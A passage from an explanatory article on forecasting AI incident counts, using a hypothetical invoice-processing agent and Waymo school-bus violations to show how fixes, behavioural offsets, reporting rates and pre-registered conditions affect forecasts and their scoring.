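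Next, the company should allow for customers who become less careful because of the fix. Suppose this cancels a quarter of the fix's benefit, which is a feedback parameter of −0.25. An 80% reduction then becomes 60%, and a 30% reduction becomes 22.5%. Leaving out the harmful update again, the three means are 9.6, 18.6 and 24, and the overall mean is 16.1. The −0.25 is only an illustration, so the company should try several values, such as 0 (mean 13.4) and −0.5 (mean 18.7).

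The number of incidents also depends on when the company installs the fix. If it installs the fix only after the first quarter of the year's invoices, it should expect 6 incidents before the fix and about 12 afterwards, or 18 in total. If it never installs the fix, it should expect 24. Publishing all three figures would show how much the forecast depends on the company's decision.

Finally, the company has to forecast how many incidents it will hear about. Suppose last year's 12 recorded incidents were 60% of the true total of 20, and publicity about the fix will raise reporting to 75%. With the offset, the company should expect about 27 incidents and hear about 20 of them. The recorded count would rise by about two-thirds, from 12 to 20, even though the true failure rate fell by a third.

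### Updating after incidents and releases

The first results show how well the fix is working. The table gives the updated probabilities after the first quarter's 1.5 million invoices, leaving out the customers' offset and the change in reporting.

| Incidents in the first quarter | Fix removes 80% | Fix removes 30% | Fix does nothing | Expected incidents in the rest of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
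| Before the results | 40% | 40% | 20% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 58% | 36% | 6% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 1% | 58% | 41% | 14.8 |

More incidents raise the forecast because they suggest that the fix is weak. But six incidents in three months might also lead the company to install a second fix. If the company expects that fix to halve the failure rate, the forecast for the rest of the year is 7.4 incidents with it and 14.8 without it. A forecaster therefore needs both the incident record, which is evidence of how well the original fix works, and an estimate of how the company will respond.

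A new release makes the earlier results less relevant. Suppose the company replaces the agent's model after the quarter that had two incidents. It is 70% confident that the fix will work as well as before, and for the remaining 30% it uses the engineers' original probabilities. The forecast for the rest of the year then rises from 7.7 to 8.4.

After a long quiet period, the company should check whether customers still make the phone calls before it lowers the forecast again.

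### Was the failure prevented, or was the forecast wrong?

A warning that leads to prevention can look like a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of at least one fraud next quarter. The company then adds the phone-call rule, and no fraud happens. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The warning scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. Scoring forecasters this way rewards them for predicting failures that nobody will prevent.

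But a forecaster can excuse any false alarm by saying that the failure was prevented. If the company acts on every warning, a forecaster who correctly says that the rule lowers the risk from 70% to 15% will have the same record as one who says so when the risk was 15% all along.

The forecaster can remove part of this excuse by registering the conditions in advance. For example, the forecast might be a 70% chance of fraud if the company does nothing and 15% if at least 90% of changes to bank details get a phone call by January 1. If the company meets the condition and no fraud follows, the second forecast applies and scores 0.0225. If only half of the changes get a call, neither forecast applies, and the forecaster can't decide afterwards which one to count.

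The registration should also fix the data source and the date of the count. Our World in Data notes that the AI Incident Database's counts for past years keep changing. The forecast based on that database used 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI gives 233. A forecaster who could choose between versions afterwards could make a forecast that narrowly missed appear correct.

Registering the conditions still leaves the 70% forecast untested. Intermediate indicators can help if the forecaster also predicts them in advance. Here, the forecaster might predict that fraudsters will try to change bank details 20 times and that phone calls will stop most of these attempts. If the company records 18 attempts and stops them all, the warning was probably right. If it records none, the threat may never have existed, or the rule may have scared fraudsters away.

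Developers could also run the old software on cases recorded by the new version, which would help show whether a fix had prevented failures. Waymo could do this with its school-bus encounters.

The best test is to compare similar cases with and without the response. If the company can't introduce the rule for every customer at once, it could choose the order at random and compare customers who already have the rule with those still waiting for it. Without random assignment, the comparison may mislead, because companies are more likely to act on the most convincing warnings and the cases without a response may be the least dangerous. A forecaster with good judgement could then seem to exaggerate the risk.

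### Comparing the forecast with a constant rate

A forecast that includes reactions should also have to beat a simple baseline, which here is last year's failure rate multiplied by next year's exposure. Last year's count of 12 would be an unfair baseline because exposure is about to double.

The table compares the forecasts for three possible results at the invoice company. The measure is likelihood, the probability each forecast gave to the actual count. The table uses the original mean of 13.4, without the offset.

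| Actual incidents | Constant rate, mean 24 | Single Poisson, mean 13.4 | Three weighted effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| 14 | 0.9% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| 24 | 8.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The weighted forecast is clearly the best if the fix works well. If the fix fails, it does worse than the constant rate, but only by a factor of about three, because it included a 20% chance of failure. The single Poisson forecast does best near 14 and badly at both ends. One year isn't enough to show which method is better, so the company should add up the logarithms of these probabilities over many forecasts.

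Austin's school-bus violations show why forecasters should allow for fixes and keep updating their forecasts. Up to 12 of the 19 violations in the 13 school weeks before Waymo's November update came from the error it corrected. If all 12 did, a forecaster could have subtracted them and expected 7 violations in the next 13 weeks. There were 6, a result about 400 times as likely under this forecast as under one that assumed another 19. This comparison relies on hindsight, because the forecaster would have needed Waymo's analysis before those 13 weeks began.

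The same forecast would have been wrong after March 2026 if Waymo's statement that it received no further citations is complete. A forecaster who kept subtracting the same 12 citations would have missed whatever else had changed.

### When should the constant rate win?

A constant rate should give the best forecast if nobody responds, if the response has no effect, or if the effect comes after the forecast period. It should also do well if reactions are weak, as in the earlier mining example with a 14% reduction.

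A simple forecast can be more accurate even when the failure rate has changed, because there may be too few incidents to measure the change. Suppose the company installed a fix in the middle of a year with about 12 incidents, and exposure was the same in both halves. It could estimate the current rate from the whole year or only from the months after the fix. The later months are more relevant but contain fewer incidents, so chance affects that estimate more. Using only the later months gives a lower average squared error if the fix cut the rate by more than about 36%. If the fix cut it by less, the whole-year average is more accurate, even though it includes data from before the fix.

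Outside information can change this result. If engineers know that the fix removed a cause responsible for a quarter of the incidents, they can subtract those incidents instead of estimating the change from a few months of counts.

An average rate is more useful for long forecasts than for short ones. In the coal-mine example with an 85% reaction, the average of 0.32 failures a year is a poor guide to the coming year but predicts the total over several decades well. An average rate may also predict the total reasonably well for an insurer covering many unrelated products, because some developers will be cautious while others have relaxed. This doesn't work if one widely reported incident makes all the developers more careful at once, or if they all use the same new model.
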